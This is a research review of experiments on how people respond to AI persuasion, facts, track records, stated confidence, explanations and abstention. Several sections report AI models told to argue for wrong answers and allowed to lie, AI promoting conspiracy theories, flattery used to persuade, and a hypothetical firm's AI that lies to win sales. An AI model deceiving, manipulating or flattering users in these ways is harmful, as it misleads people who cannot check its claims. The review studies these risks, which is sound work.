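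Much of the persuasion wore off. In September 2026, about five to ten months after most of the conversations, the AI's effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect an effect on donations. In the 2025 study, around 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Petty and Cacioppo expected attitudes to last longer if people had examined the arguments, and Costello and colleagues cite the fact that their results lasted two months as a sign that participants had done so. By that standard, people examined the political arguments less closely, but they probably also heard more about immigration and pensions in the following months than about their favourite conspiracy theory.

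### Do people notice when the facts are wrong?

When an AI offers a fact as evidence, the listener has to judge whether it is true and whether, if so, it supports the conclusion. If an AI tells the taxpayer that a court recently ruled against such penalties, she can easily see that the ruling would help her but can't tell whether it exists.

In the experts study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Listeners could hardly tell when claims were inaccurate (correlation 0.05). This is the most direct evidence that people responded to what looked like evidence without judging how good it was.

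The 2025 study is less informative on this point. After allowing for the total number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that conditions with more inaccurate claims were more persuasive. So inaccurate claims don't seem to persuade better than accurate ones, but we can't tell from the published result whether they persuade equally well or less well.

An AI can talk people into believing conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) conclude that people are not inherently better at resisting an AI that misleads them than one that informs them. Telling the AI to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, evidently because they are harder to defend with true claims alone. People were protected by this restriction rather than by their own ability to spot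 false claims.

Truth did have some advantages. Arguing against conspiracies produced more large changes of belief than arguing for them. It also strongly affected participants' mock social media posts, which arguing for conspiracies changed little. Perhaps people hesitate to repeat in public what they have only just been talked into.

In the original debunking study, a professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 sampled claims as true. Participants who trusted GPT-4 Turbo's claims were therefore right nearly every time, but the study can't show whether they would have noticed false ones. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports that such conversations build no lasting skill in telling true information from false, so participants may not have become better judges either.

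### Taking facts on trust

If people can't check the facts an AI gives them, accepting those facts means trusting the AI. On this view, the conspiracy experiments showed that people trust an AI more readily about particular facts than about its overall verdict, not that content matters instead of trust.

This reasoning is sound, and an example with invented figures shows how much trust can matter. Suppose the taxpayer thinks there is a 30% chance that she can amend without a penalty. The chance that a court has issued a helpful ruling is 80% if she can and 20% if she can't. The AI mentions a ruling whenever there is one, but sometimes invents one when there isn't.

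| Chance that the AI invents a ruling when there is none | Her credence after it mentions one |
|---|---|
| 0% | 63% |
| 10% | 56% |
| 50% | 39% |
| 100% | 30% |

If she looks up the ruling and finds it, her credence should be 63% no matter how often the AI invents things. If she can't look it up, the AI's claim about the ruling might double her credence or leave it unchanged. A long list of rulings wouldn't solve the problem, because an AI that has invented one is more likely to have invented the others.

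People who gave little weight to an AI's bare statement that their theory was false can still reasonably trust its facts. Someone may think an AI knows the melting point of steel without thinking it can judge whether the government blew up a building. Facts can also make a speaker seem more knowledgeable, as strong arguments did in Petty and colleagues' exam experiment. An AI's facts may therefore help create the trust that listeners need to believe them.

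This makes it hard to say how much of the persuasion is due to content and how much to trust. Most of ChatGPT's effect remained despite DiGiuseppe and Robison's strongest warning, but we can't attribute the rest to content alone, because people still trusted the AI to some extent. A better experiment would vary the accuracy of the claims while keeping their number and plausibility the same, and let only some participants look them up. If participants who couldn't look the claims up were persuaded just as much by false ones as by true ones, and those who could weren't, the first group must have been taking the claims on trust.

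This trust need not be specific to AI. The listeners in the experts study didn't know what they were talking to, and Boissin and colleagues found that debunking also worked when people thought their partner was human. People may simply tend to believe specific factual statements from anyone who seems to know the subject. That is often sensible, since about four in five of the AIs' political claims were accurate. However, GPT-4o's accuracy dropped to 62% when researchers told it to pack in facts, and a listener can't see such instructions. In that study, conversations with more facts generally changed people's minds more, even though a long run of facts was often a reason to trust each one a little less.

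## Do people learn from an AI's record when to believe it?

In most of the experiments on persuasion, people talked to an AI once and never learned how often it was right. Someone who keeps using the same AI can also judge it by its record. In the experiments that tested this most directly, people relied less on an AI that had misled them, but only if the researchers told them the right answers. Otherwise, an AI that had been wrong four times out of four was as persuasive as one that had been right every time.

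### Four answers, then a fifth

Jones and colleagues began by asking 123 psychology students 30 questions with two possible answers each. One was whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone drops a rock from a floating canoe into the pool. (It falls.) The questions were hard, and students got only 49% right. They also rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%.

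Each student then discussed five of the questions by text with an "adviser", for up to five minutes per question. The adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer and allowed to lie. They warned students that the adviser might be wrong, but didn't tell them it was an AI. They probably ran this experiment in spring 2025, since they used a version of the model from late February and in May registered their plans for a later experiment.

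The AI's record came from the first four conversations, which covered two questions the student had confidently got right and two they had confidently got wrong. In one group the AI argued for the right answer all four times, in another twice, and in a third never. After each conversation, students answered again and then saw the right answer. On the fifth question, the AI always argued against the student's first answer, whether or not it was right.

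| AI's record | Students who switched to its fifth answer | Rise in credence in that answer (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Right four times | 95% | 48 |
| Right twice | 80% | 30 |
| Never right | 61% | 19 |

(The last column treats a confidence of 0% as a credence of 50% in each answer.)

Students clearly relied more on the AI that had always been right than on the one that had always been wrong. There is weaker evidence that students whose AI had a mixed record differed from the other two groups. A good record also helped the AI mislead students. When it had been right four times and then argued for a wrong answer, it persuaded 96% of the 24 students in that situation.

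### Why so many students switched

The fifth question was the one each student had been least sure about, with an average confidence of 21%. Jones and colleagues assume that a student with no confidence would switch half of the time by chance, and that a student who is certain would never switch. A student with confidence *c* would then switch by chance (1 − c)/2 of the time, which averaged 40%. The 61% who followed the AI with the worst record should therefore be compared with 40%, not zero.

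The fourth question shows how much students' confidence in their own answers mattered. They had been very sure of their answers to it, and the AI that was always wrong persuaded only 35% of those it disagreed with. That figure rose to 61% on the next question because students were less sure of their answers, not because they had started to trust the AI again.

Students also needed little trust in the AI to switch to its answer. A confidence of 21% corresponds to believing one's own answer is about 60% likely to be right, so a student who followed Bayes' rule would switch to the answer of any adviser she thought was more than 60% accurate.

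Whether it was reasonable to follow an AI that had just been wrong four times depends on what the student thought beforehand. If she started with no opinion about its accuracy, updating a Beta distribution on the four mistakes would leave her expecting it to be right one time in six. Its fifth answer should then have raised her confidence in her own answer from 60% to 88%. If she had instead used similar AIs before and started at Beta(18,2), an expected accuracy of 90%, four mistakes would lower this to 75%, still enough for her to switch to the AI's answer.

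That calculation assumes that this AI was like the ones she knew, but four mistakes in a row should have made her doubt that. An AI that is right 90% of the time has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting four answers in a row wrong. She also heard an argument for the fifth answer and may have thought it was a good one.

### When nobody says who was right

In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues repeated the procedure with 128 students but never showed them the right answers. On the fifth question, the AI persuaded 90% of students when it had always been right, 88% when it had been right twice and 89% when it had never been right. It also didn't become noticeably more or less persuasive over the first four questions.

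These students took part at a different time from the first group, so other differences between the groups might have contributed. In a third experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 420 students to see the right answers or not. They also made persuasion harder by choosing as the fifth question the one that each student had most confidently got right, with an average confidence of 95%. The AI therefore always argued for a wrong answer, and the chance baseline was only about 3%. Half of the students talked to GPT-4.5, and the rest saw only a hint that named an answer without giving reasons.

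| | AI always right before | AI always wrong before |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, right answers shown | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, right answers not shown | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, right answers shown | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, right answers not shown | 19% | 16% |

The record again made a large difference when students saw the right answers and no clear difference when they didn't. (The gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance.)

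Jones and colleagues conclude that feedback is crucial for judging an AI's reliability. Their design, however, gave students without feedback very little else to judge by. Every AI agreed with the student on two of the first four questions and disagreed on the other two. The AI that was always right agreed with the student's two right answers, and the AI that was always wrong agreed with the two wrong ones. A student equally sure of all four answers would have seen the same pattern of agreement from both, and could have told them apart only by the quality of their arguments.

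Outside the experiment, how often an AI agrees with someone can indicate how accurate it is. If the taxpayer gets 70% of yes-or-no tax questions right and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, an AI that is 90% accurate will agree with her 66% of the time, and one that is 50% accurate will agree with her half the time. If she gets only half the questions right, as these students did, she will agree with any adviser half the time and can't learn anything from the agreement.

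The two-choice questions also made it harder to spot a poor adviser. In a study by Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) that Jones and colleagues discuss, participants guessed the dates of historical events and learned about their human advisers without feedback. Someone who doesn't know the exact year of the US constitution can still tell that 1450 is a bad guess. A wrong answer to a two-choice question is never that far off, and an LLM can make it sound plausible.

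Students resisted some of the AI's false claims. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, the AI persuaded 81% of the students without feedback who disagreed with it when it was right, and 48% of those who disagreed when it was wrong. Yet those who had heard only false claims were no harder to persuade on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that these students were confident enough to keep their own answers but not confident enough to conclude that the AI was unreliable.

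If so, their caution was partly justified. Across the experiments, participants were wrong on 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence. If they knew this about themselves, they would have little reason to distrust an adviser for contradicting them.

### Feedback that arrives only sometimes

Few people get feedback as complete as these students did. The taxpayer may hear from the tax office if she follows a wrong answer, but she won't hear anything if the answer was right or nobody notices the mistake. Suppose the office notices one mistake in ten, and she has followed ten of the AI's answers without hearing anything. The chance of this is 82% if the AI is right 80% of the time, and 95% if it is right 95% of the time, so hearing nothing is only about 1.2 times as likely with the better AI. If she had checked all ten answers, finding them all right would be 5.6 times as likely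 with the better AI.

She could easily mistake ten answers that drew no complaints for ten right answers. Jones and colleagues add that real outcomes often have several causes, so a failed job application may be weak evidence about the quality of the advice behind it. They tested only two conditions, immediate authoritative feedback and no feedback, so their results don't show how people learn from anything in between.

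### A conversation or a bare hint

In the third experiment, the AI persuaded 42% of students in conversation and 17% with hints. It is less clear whether the AI's record mattered more in conversation. When students got feedback, a good record raised the share who followed the AI by 46 percentage points in conversation and 19 points with hints. But it multiplied the odds of following the AI by about 7.6 in conversation and 5.2 with hints, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

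On the main measure, students seem to have learned to use or ignore the AI's answers in much the same way whether or not they had talked to it. The change in confidence suggested that the AI's record had a larger effect in conversation, but this result only just reached statistical significance. It would take a larger experiment to show whether people develop trust in conversation that they wouldn't get from watching a series of correct answers.

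### Human advisers with the same record

In their fourth experiment, registered in August 2025, Jones and colleagues compared an LLM with human advisers. They recruited US adults online, 263 of whom received advice. The LLM was GPT-5, because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. The human advisers were other participants, whom the researchers told which answer to argue for. Recipients learned the right answer after each conversation. Before the last question, every adviser had been right either twice or four times. Participants were 90% confident on average in their first answer to that question, and half of those answers were right.

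| | LLM | Human |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 83% | 65% |
| First question, adviser disagreed | 83% | 50% |
| Last question, adviser right four times before | 90% | 51% |
| Last question, adviser right twice before | 55% | 45% |

Only the rows after the first measure how many people changed their minds, because the first includes conversations in which the adviser agreed with the participant from the start. A better record clearly helped the LLM but made little difference for human advisers.

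The researchers hadn't said whether the adviser was human, but 94% of those who talked to GPT-5 correctly guessed that it was an AI. They may have learned more from its record because they expected a machine to perform more consistently than a person. A simpler explanation is that the human advisers often didn't know why their assigned answer was right. They made false statements in 35% of the conversations in which they argued for a true answer, compared with 5% for GPT-5. One said that Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall. People who hear a claim like that may not trust the adviser much more after learning that her answer was right. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would learn less from the record of a human who knew the subject.

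Jones and colleagues also conclude that trust in LLMs starts high and that people lose it rather than gain it. GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people it disagreed with on the first question and 90% on the last question after a perfect record, a rise that could be due to chance. But GPT-5 was right more often on those first questions than on the last one. On first questions where its answer was as likely to be true as false, it persuaded 74%, and the rise from there to 90% was statistically significant. The rise was less certain in another version of the comparison. Trust may therefore have grown somewhat, and the experiment could hardly have detected a large increase because trust started so high.

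### Does the truth have an advantage?

Jones and colleagues tested whether true answers were more persuasive than false ones by combining 677 conversations from all four experiments. In each conversation, the AI disagreed with the participant, and its record didn't determine whether it was right. The AI persuaded people 81% of the time when it argued for a true answer and 71% when it argued for a false one.

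Almost all of this advantage came from participants who had been sure of their answers. The estimated difference was about 1 percentage point for those who were 50% confident and about 17 points for those who were 90% confident. Among people who had started with the right answer, the AI's estimated success fell from 82% at 50% confidence to 60% at 90% confidence. Among those who had started with a wrong answer, it fell only from 83% to 77%. Confident people who were right presumably knew something that helped them find the flaw in the AI's case.

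The AI also occasionally conceded that the answer it was defending was wrong. In one question, a sourdough starter doubles every day and fills its jar on day 10, and the task is to say when the jar was half full. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to argue for day 5, it admitted in about half of the conversations that the answer was day 9. Only 12 of the 677 combined conversations contained such a concession, but without them the overall advantage of truth fell just short of statistical significance, while the link with confidence remained. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations, partly because the researchers had removed the sourdough question, but it also conceded less than GPT-4.5 on the questions both were given.

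In the fourth experiment, human advisers persuaded 65% of participants on the last question when the advisers were right and 33% when they were wrong, compared with 78% and 63% for GPT-5. Humans did worst, at 26%, when they had to argue for a wrong answer they had initially rejected, perhaps because they found it hard to argue convincingly for something they knew was false. If GPT-5 has less difficulty with this, its users will be less able to judge whether an argument is true from how it sounds. This remains uncertain, because the gap in persuasion between right and wrong answers was not significantly smaller for GPT-5 than for humans.

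### Mistakes and lies

After the first experiment, students rated from 1 to 7 how likely the adviser was to have made honest errors and how likely it was that someone had told it to mislead them. The AI that had always been wrong before the last question averaged 5.7 for honest errors and 5.9 for being told to mislead. It had been following instructions to mislead. Jones and colleagues conclude that people are bad at telling ignorance from malice.

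The students had some evidence of malice. An honest adviser who guesses has a 1 in 16 chance of getting four two-choice questions wrong, whereas an adviser who knows the answers and wants to mislead will give the wrong answer every time. But the questions invited common mistakes, and an honest adviser with the usual misconceptions might well get four wrong. The experiment also had no honest but ignorant AI for comparison, so it can't show whether students would have rated such an AI differently.

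The distinction affects how much people can rely on an AI's record. If the taxpayer thinks the firm behind the AI is misleading her, the AI's mistakes should make her suspicious of any answer that would earn the firm money, even on the kinds of questions it has usually answered correctly.

### Flattery and effort

Jones and colleagues used another OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, to label the methods advisers used in 3,563 conversations. When an LLM disagreed with someone and complimented their intelligence or reasoning in its first message, its odds of persuading them were about 2.5 times as high. That would raise a 70% success rate to about 85%.

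The researchers accounted for how each participant had opened the conversation, which makes it less likely that the AI was simply complimenting people who already seemed to agree. But they didn't randomly assign flattery, so something else may explain the link. GPT-5 was still very persuasive even though it flattered people in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions, so an AI evidently doesn't need much flattery to persuade people.

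People who enjoy thinking hard, a trait psychologists call *need for cognition*, were somewhat harder to persuade. In the first three experiments, scoring one standard deviation higher on this trait was associated with the AI succeeding about 4 percentage points less often. This is far smaller than the effect of the AI's record when students got feedback. It also doesn't show that these people were better at telling true answers from false ones, since they may have resisted both. Participants who said they knew more about physics, logic or probability got more of those questions right at the start, but they weren't harder to persuade.

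All of these results come from five short conversations in a single session, and nobody earned more for a right answer. A taxpayer with money at stake might take more notice of the AI's mistakes.

### From one task to another

People use the same AI for tasks it does well and tasks it does badly. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tested whether trust from one task carries over to the next. They had 240 US adults check grammar, plan a day's travel and answer questions about pictures. Each person did ten trials of each task, in varying order. In each trial, participants either answered themselves or let an AI answer for them, then saw the AI's answer and the right one. The researchers scripted the AI's answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures.

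After each trial, participants said how likely the AI was to get the next one right. Those who ended a task with 10 points more trust in the AI started the next task with 3 to 4 points more. Biswas and colleagues consider any such carryover irrational, because they think users should start afresh with each unrelated task.

Part of this link may exist because some people trust AIs more than others do and would give higher ratings at the start and end of every task. When the researchers compared each person only with herself, the carryover fell to 0.4 points for every 10 and was no longer statistically significant. But this comparison probably hides some of the real carryover. It uses only two changes of task per person, and someone who happened to start her second task too optimistic would tend to finish it optimistic and then start the third lower.

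A better guide is how accurate the AI had actually been, since the researchers varied the order of the tasks. Each extra 10 points of accuracy in one task raised trust at the start of the next by 0.9 points. Moving from a task with 90% accuracy, rather than one with 30%, would therefore raise it by about 5 points. This is a real effect but a modest one. (Each level of accuracy always went with the same task, so the kind of task may have contributed.)

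Also, a rational user would probably use an AI's record on one task to judge it on another. Suppose half of all AIs are strong and get 90% of answers right on both grammar and travel, and the other half are weak and get 60% right on both. A user who doesn't know which kind she has should at first expect it to get 75% of answers right on either subject. If it then gets nine out of ten grammar questions right, she should expect it to get 87% of travel questions right. Starting afresh makes sense only if skill at one task is unrelated to skill at the other. This was close to true of the scripted AI, but the participants couldn't have known that.

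Biswas and colleagues also compared how fast people learned within a task with the speed implied by their own forecasts. Before each task, participants said what they would think of the AI after one right answer and after one wrong one. Someone who starts at 60% and expects to move to 64% after a right answer or 54% after a wrong one is giving her initial opinion the weight of nine earlier answers. If her opinion is modeled as a Beta distribution, that weight determines how far she should move after each later answer.

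On average, participants moved about half as far. They may have learned too slowly, or they may have overestimated beforehand how much a single answer would sway them. Careless forecasts would also make the estimated speed of learning too low. Fewer than half of the trials passed the researchers' strictest check on the forecasts, but looser checks gave similar results.

Participants' trust in the AI was related to whether they let it answer. The odds that they did were about 21% higher with 10 points more trust in the AI and about 14% lower with 10 points more confidence in themselves.

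### What one answer suggests about another

A record helps only if the user can tell which new questions it applies to. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected nearly 19,000 examples of how people make this judgment. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed LLM was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, they didn't change their estimate.

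The researchers used these examples to train a small language model to predict when people would change their estimates. It predicted a change 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. This difference is reasonable if people expect an LLM to be right, since they then learn more from a mistake than from a right answer. People might also expect an AI that fails an easy question to fail a hard one, without expecting success on an easy question to carry over to a hard one.

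This is sensible, but it can go wrong with an LLM. In one example, Meta's Llama 2 correctly worked out a football player's position after some players had swapped places, then failed an almost identical question about a different player. People who saw the right answer had become more confident that Llama 2 would get the other question right, as a human who had answered the first correctly probably would have.

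Vafa and colleagues point out that a better AI can have a worse record on the questions people choose to give it. Suppose one AI can do only arithmetic, and another can also do multivariable calculus but not ordinary calculus. A user who sees the second AI solve an advanced problem may give it all her math problems, including the ordinary calculus it can't do. She gives the first AI only arithmetic, which it always gets right.

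They also calculated how well eight LLMs from 2024 or earlier matched people's predicted expectations. GPT-4 did best when mistakes were no worse than missed opportunities, but worst when a user would rely on an AI only if she was at least 99% sure it would be right. The scores in the 99% case were close together, from 0.379 for GPT-4 to 0.392 for the best small model. Newer models may have fewer such surprising gaps, but users would still need to know where the remaining ones are.

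### When the adviser's aims change

Even a long record on the right kind of question can mislead if the adviser's aims change. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, GPT-4.5 gave some students four right answers and then argued for a wrong one, because the researchers had told it to. The students could not have predicted this from the first four answers.

The taxpayer could face the same problem with the tax-preparation firm's AI. Suppose 95% of firms run an honest AI, and the other 5% run one that answers small questions honestly but lies whenever the truth would lose the firm a sale. Both kinds get 95% of small questions right. After a hundred small questions, there is still a 5% chance that she is using the dishonest kind, because it would have given her the same record. When the truth would lose the firm a sale, her chance of a right answer is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, and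 asking more small questions won't raise it.

The company behind an AI can also replace the model, so the taxpayer's best evidence would be recent answers about late amendments from the version she is using, checked against the tax office's rulings. She should give most weight to answers where telling the truth would have lost the company a sale.

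## How do an AI's stated confidence, explanations and agreement affect belief?

The taxpayer will rarely have a record of checked answers about late amendments, but the answer she gets may come with an "I'm fairly sure", four paragraphs of explanation or a compliment on her question. Features like these change how much people believe an answer. They can make beliefs more accurate only if they are more common in right answers than in wrong ones. In many of the experiments, the researchers deliberately kept these features unrelated to accuracy.

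### What the model's own probabilities show

An LLM calculates a probability for each word it might write next. If a question has four possible answers, A to D, a researcher can read off the probability the model gave to each letter. A model is *well calibrated* if these probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it rates at 70% are correct. Users normally see only the text, not the probabilities. Suppose a well-calibrated model gives its answer a probability of 70%, but people who read its explanation think the answer is 90% likely to be right. This 20-point difference is the *calibration gap*.

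In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) looked for this gap with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini and Google's PaLM 2. In their first experiment, 122 people in the US each read a model's answers and explanations for 40 questions and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They generally overestimated the models' accuracy. In the experiments with GPT-3.5, people's estimates differed from its actual accuracy by about 29 percentage points on average, whether or not they thought they knew the subject.

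Part of this may come from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions so that the models' probabilities were spread fairly evenly from low to high, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. Someone who assumed it was an ordinary quiz could reasonably have expected the models to score higher.

The choice of questions doesn't explain why people were so poor at telling which answers were right. Each score below is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

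| | Model's own probabilities | People who read its explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models therefore had useful information about their own accuracy, but little of it reached the reader. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training may be partly responsible. Companies train LLMs on people's choices between answers, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones, so the models may learn to write explanations that are more convincing than they should be.

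### Longer explanations and matched wording

In a second experiment, with 179 people, the models' answers began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". Some answers gave no explanation, some gave a short one and others a long one. People believed an answer more when it expressed more confidence. They also believed it more with a short explanation than with none, and more still with a long one.

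The long explanations didn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Readers scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Each question appeared about equally often in every style, so the length of an explanation was no guide to whether the answer was right. Someone who knew the subject might have found a mistake in the longer text, but most of these readers didn't know the subject.

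Steyvers and colleagues then asked what would happen if the wording matched the model's own probability. They reanalyzed the estimates they had already collected, keeping only those where the wording happened to match, such as "I am not sure" on an answer to which the model had given a low probability. In this selection, people's estimates were closer to the models' accuracy, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A real system with matched wording might do even better, since its users could learn to take its expressions of doubt seriously.

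However, people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve. An answer can be doubtful and still be the best guess. Suppose the taxpayer has four options, and the AI gives its choice a 40% chance and the other three 20% each. "I am not sure" should lower her belief in the AI's choice, but she should still pick it. In the experiments, people who rejected the model's answer were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps mainly if she can do something other than pick an option, such as ring the tax office.

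### "I'm not sure, but…"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, studied how people respond when an AI expresses doubt. They gave 404 people hard yes-or-no medical questions, most of them with answers from a fictional AI search engine. When answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but…", participants had less confidence in the AI, agreed with it less and got more questions right. "It's not clear, but…" seemed to have similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant. Participants seem to have become more accurate because they accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers, though they still accepted some.

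Kim and colleagues had placed the doubts at random on right and wrong answers, so the doubts couldn't show participants which answers were wrong. But participants could consult other sources, and the doubts may have produced this gain by prompting them to do so or to think for longer. Expressing doubt would help much less in a conversation where the user has nowhere else to look, and it could do harm if the AI were nearly always right.

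People can react strongly to an AI's expressions of confidence or doubt when they have little else to go on. In a simulated trivia task, *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". All the published percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little.

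More detail about an AI's uncertainty doesn't necessarily make people more careful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. One group saw only the answers. The other three also saw either one uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step in the reasoning, or uncertain words shaded in red. Shading the words made people agree with the AI more. Scores for each step made them check outside sources less, perhaps because the scores made the answer look already checked. None of the three displays reliably improved accuracy.

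The shaded words are a poor guide to truth. A model may give "fine" and "penalty" similar probabilities, which makes no difference to the taxpayer, and then give a high probability to a wrong deadline. Villavicencio and colleagues also balanced their questions to include both right and wrong answers, and both high and low uncertainty. If high uncertainty was as common among right answers as among wrong ones, participants couldn't have become more accurate by relying on it.

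Outside such experiments, an LLM's stated confidence may not match its accuracy. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) tested commercial LLMs and found that their confidence exceeded their accuracy on average. They were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest. The taxpayer should therefore discount "95% sure" more when the answer concerns an obscure rule than when it concerns a familiar one.

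An AI's stated confidence can be useful even when it is too high. Suppose an AI states 95% confidence in answers that are right 80% of the time, and 80% confidence in answers that are right 55% of the time. A user still learns which answers to trust more. An AI that stated 80% confidence in every answer and was right 80% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence wouldn't help a user choose between its answers.

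### Should doubt about one answer raise trust in the others?

Suppose the taxpayer knows that an AI gets 80% of yes-or-no tax questions right. Out of every 100 answers, it expresses doubt about 40, and 26 of those (65%) are right. The other 60 must then include 54 right answers (90%). She should therefore trust its doubtful answers less, and its other answers more, than those of an equally accurate AI that never expresses doubt. If she starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that the answer is yes, a doubtful "yes" should raise that to 44% and a confident one to 79%. A "yes" from the AI that never expresses doubt should raise it to 63%.

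If the AI expresses doubt at random, 80% of its answers are right whether or not it expresses doubt, so a user asking about tax should ignore the doubts. If she doesn't know the AI's overall accuracy, frequent doubts could lead her to conclude that it is unreliable on tax, which would lower her trust in all its answers.

The same reasoning applies when an AI declines to answer. If it would get 80 out of 100 questions right but declines to answer 20 that it would mostly have got wrong, the answers it does give deserve more trust. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested how people respond to this, analysing data from 455 people who made eight personal finance decisions with advice written by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each decision had two good options and two or three bad ones. Participants chose, saw the advice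 and could then change their choice, but never learned whether they or the AI had been right.

The researchers told one group that the AI would advise on every decision. They told the other group that it would advise only when it judged that its advice would help, and it then declined to advise them on two of the middle four decisions. On the last two decisions, the AI recommended a good option that the participant hadn't chosen. The table shows how often participants switched to that option. The "experts" are the 115 participants who rated their own financial skills highest.

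| | AI always advised | AI sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The two groups' responses differed significantly, though the fall among the non-experts could be due to chance. Responses depended on how skilled people thought they were, while how well they actually chose before seeing advice made no clear difference.

Participants also rated their confidence in the AI's recommendations. The AI's silences raised experts' ratings by only 2.8 points out of 100 more than other people's, which is well within the margin of error. So an admission of ignorance can make some people follow an AI's other advice more without any clear sign that they think that advice is more likely to be right.

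Wolczynski and colleagues think the silences gave experts a rest from weighing the AI's view against their own. Experts did report less mental effort (2.1 instead of 2.6 on a five-point scale), but the researchers estimate that this accounted for only about 2.3 of the roughly 15 percentage points of extra acceptance.

The constant advice may have put experts off in another way. Twice, while the AI was declining to advise one group, it recommended the other good option to the group that always got advice, even to people who had already chosen a good one. Experts could have mistaken this for an error. Among experts whose first choice was bad, acceptance of the AI's advice fell from 57% before these recommendations to 41% afterwards in the group that always got advice, while it rose from 61% to 67% in the other group. The researchers found no sign that experts who met more disagreement accepted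 less advice, but there were so few experts that they could easily have missed such an effect.

The silences were random and all the advice was sound, so a silence carried no information about the quality of the next recommendation. Accepting more advice was still a good idea, and an exploratory analysis suggests that the silences improved experts' final choices relative to other people's. If the AI had given bad advice, the same rise in acceptance would have made their choices worse.

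### Explanations and evidence

An explanation gives the taxpayer the AI's account of its reasons, while a copy of the tax office's rule lets her check that account. *Show me the evidence* compared how people used explanations and source documents. The 208 participants judged eight factual claims with help from Qwen2.5-14B, an openly available LLM from Alibaba. For each claim, they saw the AI's verdict and its percentage certainty, and could open two documents. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read one of the AI's uncertainty, and a third got no real explanation. Participants then decided whether to use the verdict or do more research.

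They used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. This corresponds to about 0.76 on the scale used for GPT-3.5 above, where readers scored 0.59, if people's impressions of right and wrong verdicts follow bell curves of equal width. The tasks were different, and every group in the fact-checking study could read the documents, so the comparison can't show how much the documents helped.

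The type of explanation had no significant effect on how often people used the AI's right or wrong verdicts. People used 63% of verdicts when the AI's certainty was high and 47% when it was low. By design, high-certainty verdicts were no more accurate than low-certainty ones, so this preference couldn't help anyone find the right verdicts.

Participants said they relied on the evidence in 68% of decisions, more than on any other source. All but three people opened at least one document, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. In an earlier study cited in the article, people clicked on an AI's linked sources only 22% to 28% of the time. Putting the evidence beside the answer probably makes people more likely to read it, although the fact-checking task also gave participants more reason to do so.

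People partly relied on explanations instead of checking the evidence themselves. In the two groups that got an explanation, 55% and 57% of people opened every document, compared with 83% of those who got none. Relying on the explanation would serve the taxpayer well if it reported the rule accurately, but she would be less likely to discover an exception it left out.

People who trusted the AI less said they used the evidence more (the correlation between trust and use was −0.29) and the explanations less (0.26). One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". But participants answered the questionnaire at the end, so some may have trusted the AI less because they had read the documents and found that its verdict didn't fit them.

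The reported correlation between trust and use of the verdicts is 0.425 overall but negative within all three groups. The groups barely differed in average trust or in how often they used the verdicts, so combining them couldn't produce a positive correlation this large. At least one set of figures is probably wrong.

People also have to judge the evidence. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants instead took numbers and statistics as a sign of quality. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and notes that access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, but that citations can raise trust even when they give an answer little support. The taxpayer has to look up a citation, as they would a court ruling the AI mentions, or trust that the AI got it right.

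### Confidence that people imagine

People form an impression of an AI's confidence even when the AI gives no indication of how confident it is. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven experiments, planned between December 2022 and September 2024. In the first, 113 participants watched a person and a robot decide which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern. After each decision, participants rated how confident the person or robot seemed, from 0 to 100. The same program generated both sets of choices, without using an LLM, so the person and the robot were equally accurate and equally fast.

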